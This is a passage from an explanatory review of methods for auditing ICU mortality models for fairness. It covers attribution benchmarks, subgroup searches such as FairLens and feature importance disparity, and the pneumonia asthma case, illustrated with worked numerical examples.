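| Shapley sampling | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
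| Feature ablation | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

ArchDetect came first for all five networks, including AutoInt. Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the inputs, did no better than a random ranking. This may be due to the settings, so it doesn't necessarily count against audits that use SHAP values. Each matrix has 24 × 164 = 3,936 entries, and estimating that many values takes many orderings. The reference values also differed, with ArchDetect using zeros and most other methods that needed one using a random number between 0 and 1 for each input.

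The results for feature ablation and occlusion also suggest that settings matter a lot. Both are occlusion methods in the earlier sense, but feature ablation replaces one input at a time, while what the study calls occlusion replaces a block of neighbouring inputs. Feature ablation came second for every network, but occlusion scored 0.920 on IMV-LSTM, slightly worse than random.

ROAR also tests attributions on a retrained model instead of the one that produced them, a limit that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge and that matters more to auditors than to developers. Suppose a network uses only "lactate" and ignores an identical column called "lactic acid". A correct attribution method ranks lactate first. After lactate is removed, the retrained model uses lactic acid instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct method scores poorly. An auditor wants to know what one particular model uses,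 but ROAR measures how much information about the outcome is lost from the data when the top-ranked features are removed.

Copied values create the same kind of redundancy on a large scale. If a method marks lactate at hour 5 but not at hour 6, the retrained model can still read the same number from hour 6. A method that marks the whole row removes every copy. ROAR therefore tends to reward methods whose top entries lie in blocks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) demonstrate this for images in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. A retrained model reached 28% accuracy when half of each image was removed as one random rectangle, and 71% when half the pixels were removed at random, although neither method used any information about the model. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model either, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Nobody has shown that ArchDetect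 won for this reason. Comparing it with a random baseline that removes whole rows instead of scattered entries would show how much of its lead remains.

### How ArchDetect works

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, built ArchDetect to find pairs of inputs that affect a prediction jointly. Liu is also an author of the Boston study, so the winning method came from the group that ran the comparison. For that comparison, Meng and colleagues reduced it to single inputs. With a reference of zero, the score of input *i* is

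$$\text{ArchDetect}_i=\left(\frac{f(x_i\text{ alone})-f(0)}{x_i}\right)^2$$

where *f*(*x*ᵢ alone) is the prediction when every other input is zero. In the earlier example with two inputs, heart rate alone raises the prediction by 0.06, lactate alone by 0.12, and the two together by 0.30. Suppose the rescaled inputs are 2 for heart rate and 3 for lactate. Heart rate scores (0.06 / 2)² = 0.0009 and lactate (0.12 / 3)² = 0.0016. The extra 0.12 that appears only when both are present counts for neither, which is odd for a method designed to find joint effects.

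Dividing by *x*ᵢ makes ArchDetect measure sensitivity. In a linear model, the score is the squared weight, whatever the patient's value or the background. ArchDetect would therefore avoid the false difference in the antibiotic example, because every treated patient would score 1. But an untreated patient has an input of 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Meng and colleagues don't say what score such an input receives, although many of their features, such as the chronic conditions, take only the values 0 and 1.

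### How much the models relied on demographic features

The researchers pooled the scores by ranking the features for each patient, averaging each feature's rank over all patients and sorting the features by average rank. Averaging ranks keeps a few patients with extreme scores from dominating the list, but it discards the size of the scores, so a feature that narrowly comes tenth counts the same as one that comes tenth by a wide margin.

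Any two networks that took the hourly data as input shared at least 44 of their top 50 features. Meng and colleagues regard such agreement as necessary for a correct attribution method, because the true set of important features is unique. That would hold if the goal were to learn what predicts death. But different networks can rely on different inputs, so a method that returned the same list for every network would be useless for an audit, despite its perfect agreement. Lactate, for example, was in the top 50 for IMV-LSTM but for none of the other networks. Meng and colleagues describe the others as underestimating it, but those networks may have used it less.

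To check the networks against medical knowledge, the study collected the 37 features used in six established severity scores. The networks' combined top-50 lists contain 65 features, including 26 of those 37. A random choice of 65 from the 164 features would include about 15 of them, so the match is better than chance but far from complete. The other 39 features are mainly laboratory results, chronic conditions and demographic features, and the demographic features prompted the fairness analysis. But a place in the top 50 doesn't show how much a prediction depends on ethnicity or age. Retraining the networks without the demographic features would have shown how much accuracy they add, and changing only a patient's ethnicity entry would have shown how much the predicted risk changes.

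The study then calculated each feature's mean absolute attribution within each demographic group. Because the methods use different scales, the researchers compared the feature's rank in each group instead. The ethnicity feature ranked highest for white patients, the sex feature for men, and the age feature for patients aged 78 or over. The pattern was similar across four networks. Meng and colleagues found the ethnicity result most striking because they saw no medical reason for a model to use ethnicity more for one group than for another.

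One possible reason is the way the groups were numbered. Ethnicity seems to be a single input, so each group must have a number, but the main text doesn't give the numbers. Common software assigns them alphabetically from zero, which would make Asian patients 0, Black patients 1, Hispanic patients 2, others 3 and white patients 4. In a linear model with a random reference between 0 and 1, the mean absolute attribution would then be 0.5 times the weight for Asian patients and 3.5 times the weight for white patients, a sevenfold difference due entirely to the numbering. This can't explain every result, because the same calculation gives men and women equal averages, and the insurance feature seems to have mattered most for Medicare patients, who would not be last alphabetically. Retraining the networks with the groups numbered in a different order would show how much of the ethnicity result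 remains.

### Accuracy and ventilation in each group

Meng and colleagues measured fairness by computing the AUC separately within each group:

| | AUC, all patients | Lowest group AUC | AUC, patients with cancer | Lowest group AUC among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.900 | 0.832 | 0.795 | 0.546 |
| LSTM | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.842 | 0.726 |
| Convolutional network | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.696 |
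| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.839 | 0.778 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

The cancer columns cover patients with blood cancers or metastatic tumours. The study describes the models as generally fair for all patients, with gaps of at most 0.08 between groups and especially small gaps between ethnic groups. For the cancer patients it gives a largest gap of 0.11, but that figure summarises five networks. AutoInt alone drops from 0.795 to 0.546 in the smallest group, barely better than guessing. That low score may rest on very few deaths, and the study gives no confidence interval.

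Groups with higher mortality had lower AUCs (correlation −0.92), as expected if case mix explains the gaps. Among patients under 55, many are clearly recovering and a few are clearly dying, so they are easy to rank by risk. Most patients over 78 have a raised risk, and their risks differ less clearly. A lower AUC for older patients therefore doesn't show that the model fails to account for them.

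The study also tested whether more important demographic features go with larger disparities, as expected. It plotted the importance of each of the five features against the lowest AUC among the groups that feature defines. Two of the eleven attribution methods showed the expected trend, and only for one of the three fairness measures. In those plots, age was the most important feature and had the largest accuracy gap, while ethnicity and sex were the least important. Age predicts death and the oldest patients are the hardest to rank, so age alone could produce much of the trend.

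Treatment with breathing support, which the study counted in five forms from oxygen to invasive ventilation, also differed between groups. Black patients were less likely than others to receive it and received it for less time on average. Single patients received less than married ones. Older patients received more, which may well reflect medical need. Meng and colleagues warn that many hidden confounders could explain such differences and that they can't tell intentional discrimination from other causes. They give the same caveat for the importance of ethnicity, because they couldn't identify which other features correlate strongly with it. They leave the causal analysis to future work.

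The main findings stayed much the same between the preprint and the published article, but the conclusions changed. The abstract of the preprint, *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021), calls all the mortality models "generally fair". The published abstract drops this phrase and lists the models' unequal reliance on racial attributes as a form of unfairness observed in the study, although the body of the article still says the models are fair in general. The claim of fairness is based on accuracy within each group, while the claim of unfairness is based on group importance. Neither measure is enough to determine whether the models are fair.

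### Unequal importance with equal errors

Suppose a finger sensor reads oxygen saturation correctly in group A but 3 points too high in group B, and B makes up 20% of the unit. A model computes its risk score as 95 minus the reading, plus 3 for patients in B. Two patients with the same true saturation of 90 look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 90 | 93 |
| Risk score | 5 | 5 |
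| SHAP value of the group input | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| Risk score without the group input | 5 | 2 |

The group input has a mean absolute attribution four times as large in B as in A. An auditor who equated unequal importance with unfairness would object to this model, even though it gives equally ill patients the same score and, if the two groups are otherwise alike, has the same error rates for both. Deleting the group input would make the model unfair, because an alarm set at a score of 5 would then go off at a true saturation of 90 for patients in A, but only at 87 for patients in B.

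Comparing AUCs would not reveal the harm. Deleting the input lowers every score in B by 3 points, so the order of the patients within B doesn't change, and neither does the group's AUC. Meng and colleagues chose the AUC partly because it doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, but a hospital that uses one threshold for everyone needs to know the error rates at that threshold.

### Equal importance with unequal errors

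A model can also treat groups differently without having ethnicity as an input. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 equally ill patients and 20 deaths, but doctors ventilate 60 patients in A and only 40 in B. The model's only input is whether a patient is on a ventilator. Across both groups, 30 of the 100 ventilated patients die, as do 10 of the 100 others, so the model predicts a risk of death of 0.30 for ventilated patients and 0.10 for the rest. It raises an alarm at 0.30.

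| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among ventilated patients | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 |
| Deaths among other patients | 2 of 40 | 8 of 60 |
| Mean predicted risk (true risk 0.20) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Mean absolute attribution of ventilation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Signed mean of ventilation | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Deaths without an alarm | 10% | 40% |

Ethnicity has no attribution because the model never receives it, and ventilation has the same mean absolute attribution in both groups. Yet the model misses four times as many deaths in B as in A. The signed mean attribution does reveal the problem, because it differs between the groups by 0.04, the same amount as their mean predicted risks. Adding the patient's group as an input could help, because the model could then assign unventilated patients a risk of 13% in B and 5% in A.

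The verdict also depends on which error the auditor counts. The model raises false alarms for 42 of the 80 survivors in A and 28 of the 80 in B, so B does better by that measure, but 30% of alarms are correct in each group. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman and Hashem, 2026) compared several ways of making real MIMIC-IV mortality models fairer, and the assessments differed substantially between accuracy, sensitivity and false-positive rate. Single-trait summaries also hid differences in error rates between groups defined by ethnicity, sex and insurance together, even some of the larger ones. This is one reason other researchers developed automated subgroup searches.

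The Boston networks had inputs that could act like the ventilator in the example. The top 50 features for IMV-LSTM include the oxygen flow that staff set and what appears to be an alarm limit on the oxygen monitor. More generally, removing a demographic input rarely removes the information. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets, one of them from an earlier version of MIMIC, in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). In every dataset, a classifier could predict a person's demographic group from the other inputs clearly better than chance.

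Some recent research still infers fairness from similar attributions. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2025 study of American health records outside intensive care, compared mean absolute SHAP values between racial and ethnic groups. It found no significant difference for most of the leading features, nor in the correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP value, and concludes that this reinforces the fairness of the predictions. The ventilator model would pass both tests, because its mean absolute attributions are identical across groups and the correlation between ventilation and its attribution is exactly 1 in each group.

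*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) compared which features a language model depended on for different patient groups, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical profiles. Similarity was at least 0.996 between men and women and at least 0.991 between ethnic groups, but with the basic prompt it was only 0.966 between patients under and over 60. Prompts meant to improve fairness raised the age figure to between 0.977 and 0.994. The order matches the Boston networks, in which age also mattered most. But older and younger patients arrive with different illnesses, so a good model should have somewhat different profiles for them, and making the profiles more alike is not an improvement in itself.

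### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

All these comparisons assume that the attributions describe the model equally well for every group. Balagopalan and colleagues tested that assumption for simple models that imitate a complex one, using "fidelity" to mean how well the simple model imitates the complex one. If a decision tree reproduces a network's yes-or-no predictions for 96% of men and 92% of women, the fidelity gap is 4 points and the explanation is less reliable for women.

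The team trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of the datasets, which covered intensive care (21,139 patients), income, law students' bar exams and reoffending. They explained each model with four methods. SHAP and LIME explain single predictions, and LIME does so by fitting a small linear model to predictions for slightly altered copies of the patient. The other two, a decision tree and a generalised additive model (a sum of one curve per input), approximate the whole model.

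In the intensive care data, the explanations' agreement with the models differed by only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points between men and women. The gaps in AUC, which here measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's classifications, were as large as 8.1 points, for a decision tree that imitated the logistic regression. The logistic regression's own AUC for predicting death differed by only 3.6 points between the sexes, so the explanation's performance varied more by sex than the model's did. The largest gap in the study was for LIME on the bar exam data, where agreement in the worst-off racial group was 21 points below the average.

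SHAP had no gap when it used every input, but only because SHAP values add up to the prediction by definition. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the inputs, as a hospital does when it shows doctors a list of the top ten. Suppose the top ten features account for 0.27 of a 0.30 rise in risk for a typical patient in one group, but only 0.18 of the same rise in another. The second group's list leaves 40% of the rise unexplained. An auditor with the attribution matrices can calculate the unexplained share for every group.

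Balagopalan and colleagues tried three ways to narrow the gaps in fidelity between groups. For LIME, they trained each small linear model twice, giving extra weight the second time to the cases the first attempt got wrong. This narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets when the model being explained was a neural network. For decision trees, they balanced the number of people from each group in the training data, which made little difference on most datasets. They also trained fairer neural networks on the intensive care and bar exam data. In the intensive care data, the decision tree's gap in agreement fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points, but its gap in AUC rose from 3.0 to 4.1, a change no larger than the variation between training runs. A fairer model therefore doesn't guarantee equally good explanations, and they recommend measuring fidelity separately for each group and telling users about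 any remaining gap.

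## Three searches for subgroups that a model treats differently

The Boston study compared groups that the researchers had chosen in advance, and such comparisons can miss a pattern that runs along other lines. Suppose a model predicts death in intensive care. A large infusion of fluids raises the predicted risk by 0.10 in patients with heart failure and lowers it by 0.10 in everyone else. Half the men and half the women have heart failure, and half the patients in each of these four groups received fluids. If an occlusion method compares each prediction with the one the model makes without the fluids, the averages are:

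| Group | Signed mean for fluids | Mean absolute attribution for fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0 | 0.05 |
| Patients with heart failure | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Patients without heart failure | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Comparing men with women shows no difference. The signed means for patients with and without heart failure reveal the pattern, but the auditor would have to think of heart failure first. Checking every possible group is impractical. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3²⁰ groups, or about 3.5 billion.

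### Recursive partitioning of attributions

Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*, let an algorithm choose the groups by building a decision tree from many patients' attributions. The algorithm starts from a table with one row per patient and one column per input variable. For every variable *i*, it tries dividing the patients by their values of that variable, for example into those with and without a diagnosis, and calculates

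$$G_i=\frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{p\in S_L}a^p_i-\frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{p\in S_R}a^p_i$$

where *S_L* and *S_R* are the two sets of patients and *a* is the attribution of the variable used for the split. It makes the split with the largest difference, ignoring the sign, and then repeats the search within each set.

In the fluids example, splitting on fluids first gives a difference of zero, because the attributions of the treated patients cancel. Splitting on heart failure first works better. Removing the diagnosis lowers the predicted risk by 0.20 for patients who received fluids and does not change it for the others, so the diagnosis has a mean attribution of 0.10 among patients with heart failure and 0 among the rest. Splitting each set on fluids then gives a difference of 0.10 in both, with opposite signs, so the tree recovers the pattern.

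The tree would not find the pattern if heart failure also lowered the risk by 0.10 on its own. The attribution of heart failure would then be +0.10 in half the patients with the diagnosis and −0.10 in the other half, and neither variable would seem worth splitting on. It also can't divide patients by a trait that the model doesn't receive, because such a trait has no attribution.

The splitting rule does avoid the false difference in the earlier antibiotic example, because it compares treated with untreated patients.

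A large tree will contain splits that fit only the patients used to build it. The algorithm therefore removes the weakest branches step by step and keeps the version with the highest total split strength in held-out patients. A split whose direction reverses in these patients lowers the total. For example, two splits might have strengths of 0.30 and 0.05 in the original patients but 0.25 and −0.02 in the held-out ones. The tree with both splits then totals 0.23 and the tree with only the first totals 0.25, so the algorithm keeps the smaller tree. This test is lenient, because a split that reflects chance will keep its direction about half the time.

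### RETAIN and the palliative-care code

Yang and colleagues tried the method on RETAIN, a network that predicts medical events from a patient's past visits. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN to provide its own attributions, which they call contributions. It uses attention, which means it computes how much weight to give each part of the record in a given prediction.

RETAIN first converts the codes of each visit into a list of numbers by simple addition. Two recurrent networks then read the visits backwards from the most recent. One gives each visit *j* a single weight α, and these weights add up to 1. The other gives each visit a list of weights β between −1 and 1, one for every number in the visit's list. The model multiplies the visits by both sets of weights, adds them up and converts the result to a probability. The contribution of code *k* at visit *j* is

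$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W\bigl(\beta_j\odot e_k\bigr)\,x_{j,k}$$

where *e* is the code's list of numbers, *W* holds the output weights, and *x* is 1 if the visit includes the code and 0 if not. With lists of only one number, a code with α = 0.6, β = 0.5, *e* = 1.5 and *W* = 2 contributes 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the score before its conversion to a probability.

The formula holds the attention weights fixed, although they also depend on the codes. Suppose a code from another visit contributes 0.4 with α = 0.4, so the total score is 1.3. If deleting the first code raises that visit's α to 0.7, the remaining code contributes 0.7. The score then falls by 0.6, although the formula assigns 0.9 to the deleted code.

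An absent code always contributes zero, so when the tree splits on a code, the strength of the split is the code's average contribution among the patients who have it. A rare code with a strong effect can therefore outrank a common one with a moderate effect. Yang and colleagues required at least 100 patients in each set, which limits how rare the code can be.

Yang and colleagues trained RETAIN on diagnosis codes from MIMIC to predict death in intensive care. The most relevant code in the resulting tree was "convalescence and palliative care in 1 month", with a mortality of 85.3%. A code for jaundice in newborns appeared to protect strongly against death. They find both results reasonable, because palliative care suggests that doctors have run out of treatments and jaundice is rarely fatal. They don't comment on most of the other codes, citing their lack of medical knowledge.

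An auditor should be less satisfied with the palliative-care code. It records a decision by staff who already expected the patient to die, so they learn nothing new from a high predicted risk. Such patients are also easy to classify and may make the model look more accurate than it is for patients whose outcome is still uncertain. The auditor could measure the accuracy again without them and see which codes then appear at the top of the tree. The jaundice code identifies the patient as a newborn, and the model may be using it mainly as a sign of age. The 85.3% describes the patients, and a code can be associated with high mortality even if the model ignores it. The strength of the split is the evidence that the model uses the code.

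The same paper has a clearer example of a tree exposing a fault. A text classifier distinguished articles about Christianity from articles about atheism with 92% accuracy, but its tree split first on words such as "Posting" and "rutgers", which have nothing to do with religion. Other researchers had already found this fault in single articles, and the tree confirmed that it affected the whole collection.

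### Retraining changes the contributions

Yang and colleagues write that RETAIN's contributions are unstable when the network is retrained on resampled data. They give no figures, but cite *Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting High Utilizers in Health Care* (Yang, Delcher and colleagues, 2017), which forecasts spending on costly patients. They say they wanted to see whether the tree makes sense despite the instability of individual contributions. But they report a tree for only one trained network, which can't show whether retraining would produce a similar tree.

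Averaging over 1,000 patients reduces errors that vary independently between them, from a standard deviation of 0.10 to about 0.003. But if retraining moves the credit from one code to a related code in every patient, the average moves by the full amount. Held-out patients don't reveal this instability, because their contributions come from the same trained network. To measure it, an auditor could retrain RETAIN 20 times, build a tree each time and count how often the palliative-care code comes first.

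If the trees differed, each could still correctly describe its own network. A hospital that uses one fixed network needs the tree for that network and has to repeat the audit after every update. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they also have no measure of how faithfully the tree represents the model and no confidence intervals for the strength of the splits.

### Feature importance disparity

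Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for the group in which a feature's average attribution differs most from its average in the whole population. For feature *j*, group *G* and a population of *n* people, the average disparity is

$$\text{disparity}_{j,G}=\left|\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p\in G}a^p_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}a^p_j\right|$$

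This disparity is the distance between two signed means, so case mix can distort it, as it did in the antibiotic example, where sepsis patients would have a disparity of 0.72. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that part of a disparity can come from a correlation between the feature and the traits that define the group. They present the method as a way to find groups worth investigating, not as proof of bias.

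The search covers groups defined by sensitive attributes such as race, sex, age and marital status. A group can combine any number of them. Each attribute has a weight, and everyone whose weighted sum exceeds a cutoff belongs to the group. Instead of testing the combinations one at a time, the algorithm solves a series of prediction problems:

1. Compute the attribution of one feature for every person.
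2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this attribution from the sensitive attributes.
3. Put the people with the highest predicted attributions in the group.
4. If the group is too large or too small, change the penalty on its size, which in effect moves the cutoff, and repeat.

A second run looks for the lowest attributions. Chang and colleagues repeated the search for five ranges of group size, from 1–5% to 20–25% of the population. The search took seconds for most features and about half an hour for the slowest. They prove that it comes close to the largest disparity in a manageable number of rounds if a perfect solver handles the second and third steps. Linear regression only approximates such a solver. It could miss a group made up of older men and younger women, for example, if neither age nor sex alone is associated with high attributions.

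None of the four datasets is clinical. These are the largest disparities with SHAP values:

| Dataset | People | Predicted outcome | Feature | Mean, everyone | Mean, group | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 395 | Mathematics grade | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| Bank | 30,488 | Signing up for an account | Interest rate between banks | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3% |
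| Folktables | 50,008 | Income above $50,000 | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |

Chang and colleagues also express disparities as ratios. Using LIME attributions, they report that age is on average 225 times more important for one group in Folktables, a set of American census data. But the published means are −0.0007 for everyone and −0.11 for the group, a ratio of about 157, and rounding can't explain why this falls short of 225. Neither ratio is very informative, because positive and negative attributions cancel in the overall mean, and dividing by a number close to zero can make even a modest difference look enormous. The difference between the two means, about 0.11, is a better guide.

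In a separate example from COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, the number of earlier offences mattered much more for a group that consisted largely of Native American and African American men. Yet the model's accuracy and false-positive rate were each only about 1% worse in this group than overall. Training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false-positive rate by 7.5%. The search was useful here because it found people whom a separate model could serve better.

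### Held-out data and a planted difference

Chang and colleagues chose the groups on one part of the data and measured the disparities on a held-out part, usually 20% of the total. For LIME, SHAP and a gradient method, the disparities and group sizes were similar in both parts. A variant that compares regression coefficients was less reliable. The Student dataset is too small for much confidence, since 2% of its held-out half is about four pupils.

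They also created two artificial datasets of 4,000 people. In the first, the outcome was unrelated to race, sex or age, so there was no real disparity to find. The largest disparity the search reported was 0.13, which is tiny for an outcome with a standard deviation of about 7. In the second, they made one feature, *x*₂, count 50 times as much for older Hispanic people, who made up about 13% of the population. The search reported disparities of 27.13 for being Hispanic, 10.6 for age and 1.78 for *x*₂. The next largest was 0.03. The group it found for being Hispanic contained 64% of the older Hispanic people.

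The search thus found the affected people but ranked *x*₂, the feature whose effect had changed, only third, probably because it used the signed mean. *x*₂ had the same average inside and outside the planted group, so its much larger positive and negative attributions inside the group mostly cancelled. The same problem would arise in the fluids example. With SHAP values and the whole unit as background, the signed mean for fluids is zero for patients with and without heart failure, because half the patients in each group received them. An auditor who relied on the disparity for fluids would conclude that the model treats the two groups alike. Comparing the attributions of treated and untreated patients within each group, as the splitting rule in recursive partitioning does, would reveal the difference.

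### FairLens

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2020) starts its search from the model's mistakes. It divides patients into groups by preset attributes, ranks the groups by how badly the model performs, and lists the diagnoses that the model predicts too often or too rarely in a chosen group. It then uses an explanation method to look for the parts of the patients' histories that led to one of these errors. FairLens needs only the model's predictions, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product whose workings are secret.

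Panigutti and colleagues worked through such a case with DoctorAI, a recurrent network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. They trained it on MIMIC-IV patients with at least two admissions and audited it on 9,662 others. The ten diagnoses that DoctorAI ranked most likely included 48% of the correct ones, compared with 64% on its original developers' data. The researchers grouped patients by sex, ethnicity, age and insurance, alone and in every combination, which gave 432 groups.

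The ranking compares how often the model predicts each diagnosis for a group with how often that diagnosis appears in the group's records. Errors can cancel out. If the model predicts hypertension for ten patients who don't have it and misses ten who do, the two frequencies match and the comparison shows no problem.

The group with the largest disparity consisted of just 16 Black men aged 15 to 25 with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The model overpredicted mood disorders for them by 0.278 in relative frequency and underpredicted schizophrenia by 0.082. The next three groups had 34, 52 and 85 members. The group of 34 consists of the men in the group of 52, so these are not three separate findings.

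To explain the excess of mood disorders, FairLens collected the patients with the wrong prediction and counted the codes in their explanations. The three leading factors were the absence of syringomyelia (a cavity in the spinal cord), the presence of suicidal thoughts and of a code for giving birth to a single live baby. The last factor is baffling in a group of men. The explanation may cover a wider group that includes women, since the discussion of this result mentions only young Black patients with Medicaid. Or the explanation method may have tested altered histories that no man could have. Panigutti and colleagues don't comment on it. The absence of syringomyelia also explains little, because nearly all patients lack this rare disease.

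Suicidal thoughts are a sensible reason to predict a mood disorder, so their presence doesn't explain why the prediction was wrong. FairLens explains only the wrong predictions. To find what distinguishes them, an auditor would also have to explain the correct predictions of mood disorders in the same group and see which codes are more common among the wrong ones.

### Comparing the searches

| | Recursive partitioning | Feature importance disparity | FairLens |
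|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Each patient's attributions | Gaps between a group's mean attribution and everyone's | Gaps between predicted and recorded diagnoses |
| Defines groups by | The model's inputs | Weighted combinations of sensitive attributes | Combinations of preset attributes |
| Needs the true outcomes to rank groups | No | No | Yes |
| Clinical test | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check of the groups on other data | Chooses the size of the tree | Measures the disparities again | None reported |

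The two searches based on attributions can run before outcomes are known, which is useful for a model that predicts events months ahead. But the groups they find may have no more errors than others. FairLens finds groups in which the predictions are wrong, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. However, it would miss a model that is equally accurate for two groups but relies on treatment in one and physiology in the other. If outcomes are available, an auditor would do better to look for errors first and then use attributions to investigate them.

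A newer method, *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), groups people with similar features and attributions. After each grouping, it recomputes the attributions using only the group's members as background, then regroups the people. This keeps the explanation specific to the group, but a treatment that nearly everyone in the group receives will again seem unimportant. The tests used invented patients, bicycle rentals and images of digits, but no real clinical data. The groups also changed considerably between runs. Agreement between runs was 0.41 for the invented patients and 0.33 for the digits, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

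### False discoveries

A search through many groups will find some large differences by chance. If a model worked equally well in all 432 FairLens groups and an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about 22 would appear to differ. The groups overlap, so false alarms would tend to cluster, but the overlap doesn't change their expected number.

Small groups are the most likely to reach the top of the ranking. Suppose a quarter of patients have a certain diagnosis and the model predicts it at the right rate. By chance, about 4% of groups of 16 patients will have a recorded share at least 25 percentage points away from the predicted 25%. In a group of 1,600, the typical deviation is about one point. Panigutti and colleagues observe that disparities vary most among the smaller groups and suggest that rare patients may be treated unfairly. They may be right, but chance alone would produce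 the same pattern, and they report no significance test.

One remedy is to shuffle the patients' attributes. The auditor keeps each patient's predictions and diagnoses together but assigns the patient another patient's sex, ethnicity, age and insurance. This preserves the size of every group but removes any real connection between the attributes and the model's errors. The auditor then repeats the whole search on perhaps 1,000 shuffled datasets and counts how often chance produces a leading group as extreme as the real one. The comparison should account for group size, or the noise in the smallest groups will hide real problems in larger ones. Even if chance rarely produces such an extreme group, the result could still be due to case mix, because shuffling also removes differences in illness between the groups.

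Measuring the disparity again in held-out data, as Chang and colleagues did, guards against the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of many values. Some of that exaggeration can return if the researcher then picks the most striking held-out result. Chang and colleagues tried five size ranges on the 52 features in Folktables, so they could choose from up to 260 results for each attribution method. The two parts of the Folktables data agree closely, which suggests that this choice matters little there, but it could matter for the four pupils in the Student dataset. Splitting the 16 young men in the FairLens audit would leave eight in each half, too few to confirm a disparity. A hospital would need records from later patients or from other hospitals to find out whether the model fails such patients.

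## Pneumonia risk and laboratory orders: when a model learns from the care given

A set of pneumonia models from the mid-1990s learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The models' predictions for patients with asthma were accurate, so a search for groups with many errors, such as FairLens, would have missed this fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case and reanalyses some of the data with a model whose rules are visible.

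### The asthma rule

The original project compared ways of predicting a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

A less accurate candidate model learned readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real in the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers give no figures for this effect, and patients with asthma may also have sought help earlier.

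The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They could fix it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they had no way to find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also receive more intensive treatment, in which case a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned a negative weight for asthma, but they could change the weight by hand.

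An auditor could now check a network for the asthma rule directly, by changing each patient's asthma entry and running the model again. But the auditor would have to suspect asthma first. Pooled attributions cover every input, so they could reveal a rule that nobody thought to look for.

### Why an accurate rule can be dangerous

A model trained on hospital records estimates the risk under the care that patients actually received. If *x* stands for a patient's characteristics and *a* for the type of care, the model learns

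$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,a)$$

Deciding whom to admit requires a different quantity, the risk if the patient stays at home. Invented figures show how far apart the two can be, assuming that the patients in each column are otherwise alike:

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share admitted under existing practice | 95% | 50% |
| Risk of death if admitted | 5% | 8% |
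| Risk of death at home | 25% | 14% |
| Risk the model learns | 6% | 11% |

The model's predicted 6% risk of death for asthma patients is correct, since 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. But if the hospital admits only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, it will send every asthma patient home, and a quarter of them will die. With 1,000 patients in each column, total deaths would rise from 170 to 330.

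Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the danger, because those patients received the same care as the ones in the training data. Correcting the rule would make the model look worse on this test, because if it predicted 25% mortality for asthma patients, that would be four times their recorded rate.

### How an additive model shows the rule

Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes some pairs of inputs:

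$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the risk of death, and each *f* is a curve for a single input or a heat map for a pair. Training fits the curves first, then looks for pairs that explain what remains. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which with the 46 single inputs makes 56 terms. The temperature curve shows how much any temperature adds to any patient's score, apart from the pair terms. For instance, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which more than doubles the odds of death.

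The additive model was trained on 9,847 patients and had an AUC of 0.858 on 4,352 others, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison doesn't include the old neural networks, but they had led logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model recovered most of their advantage while remaining readable.

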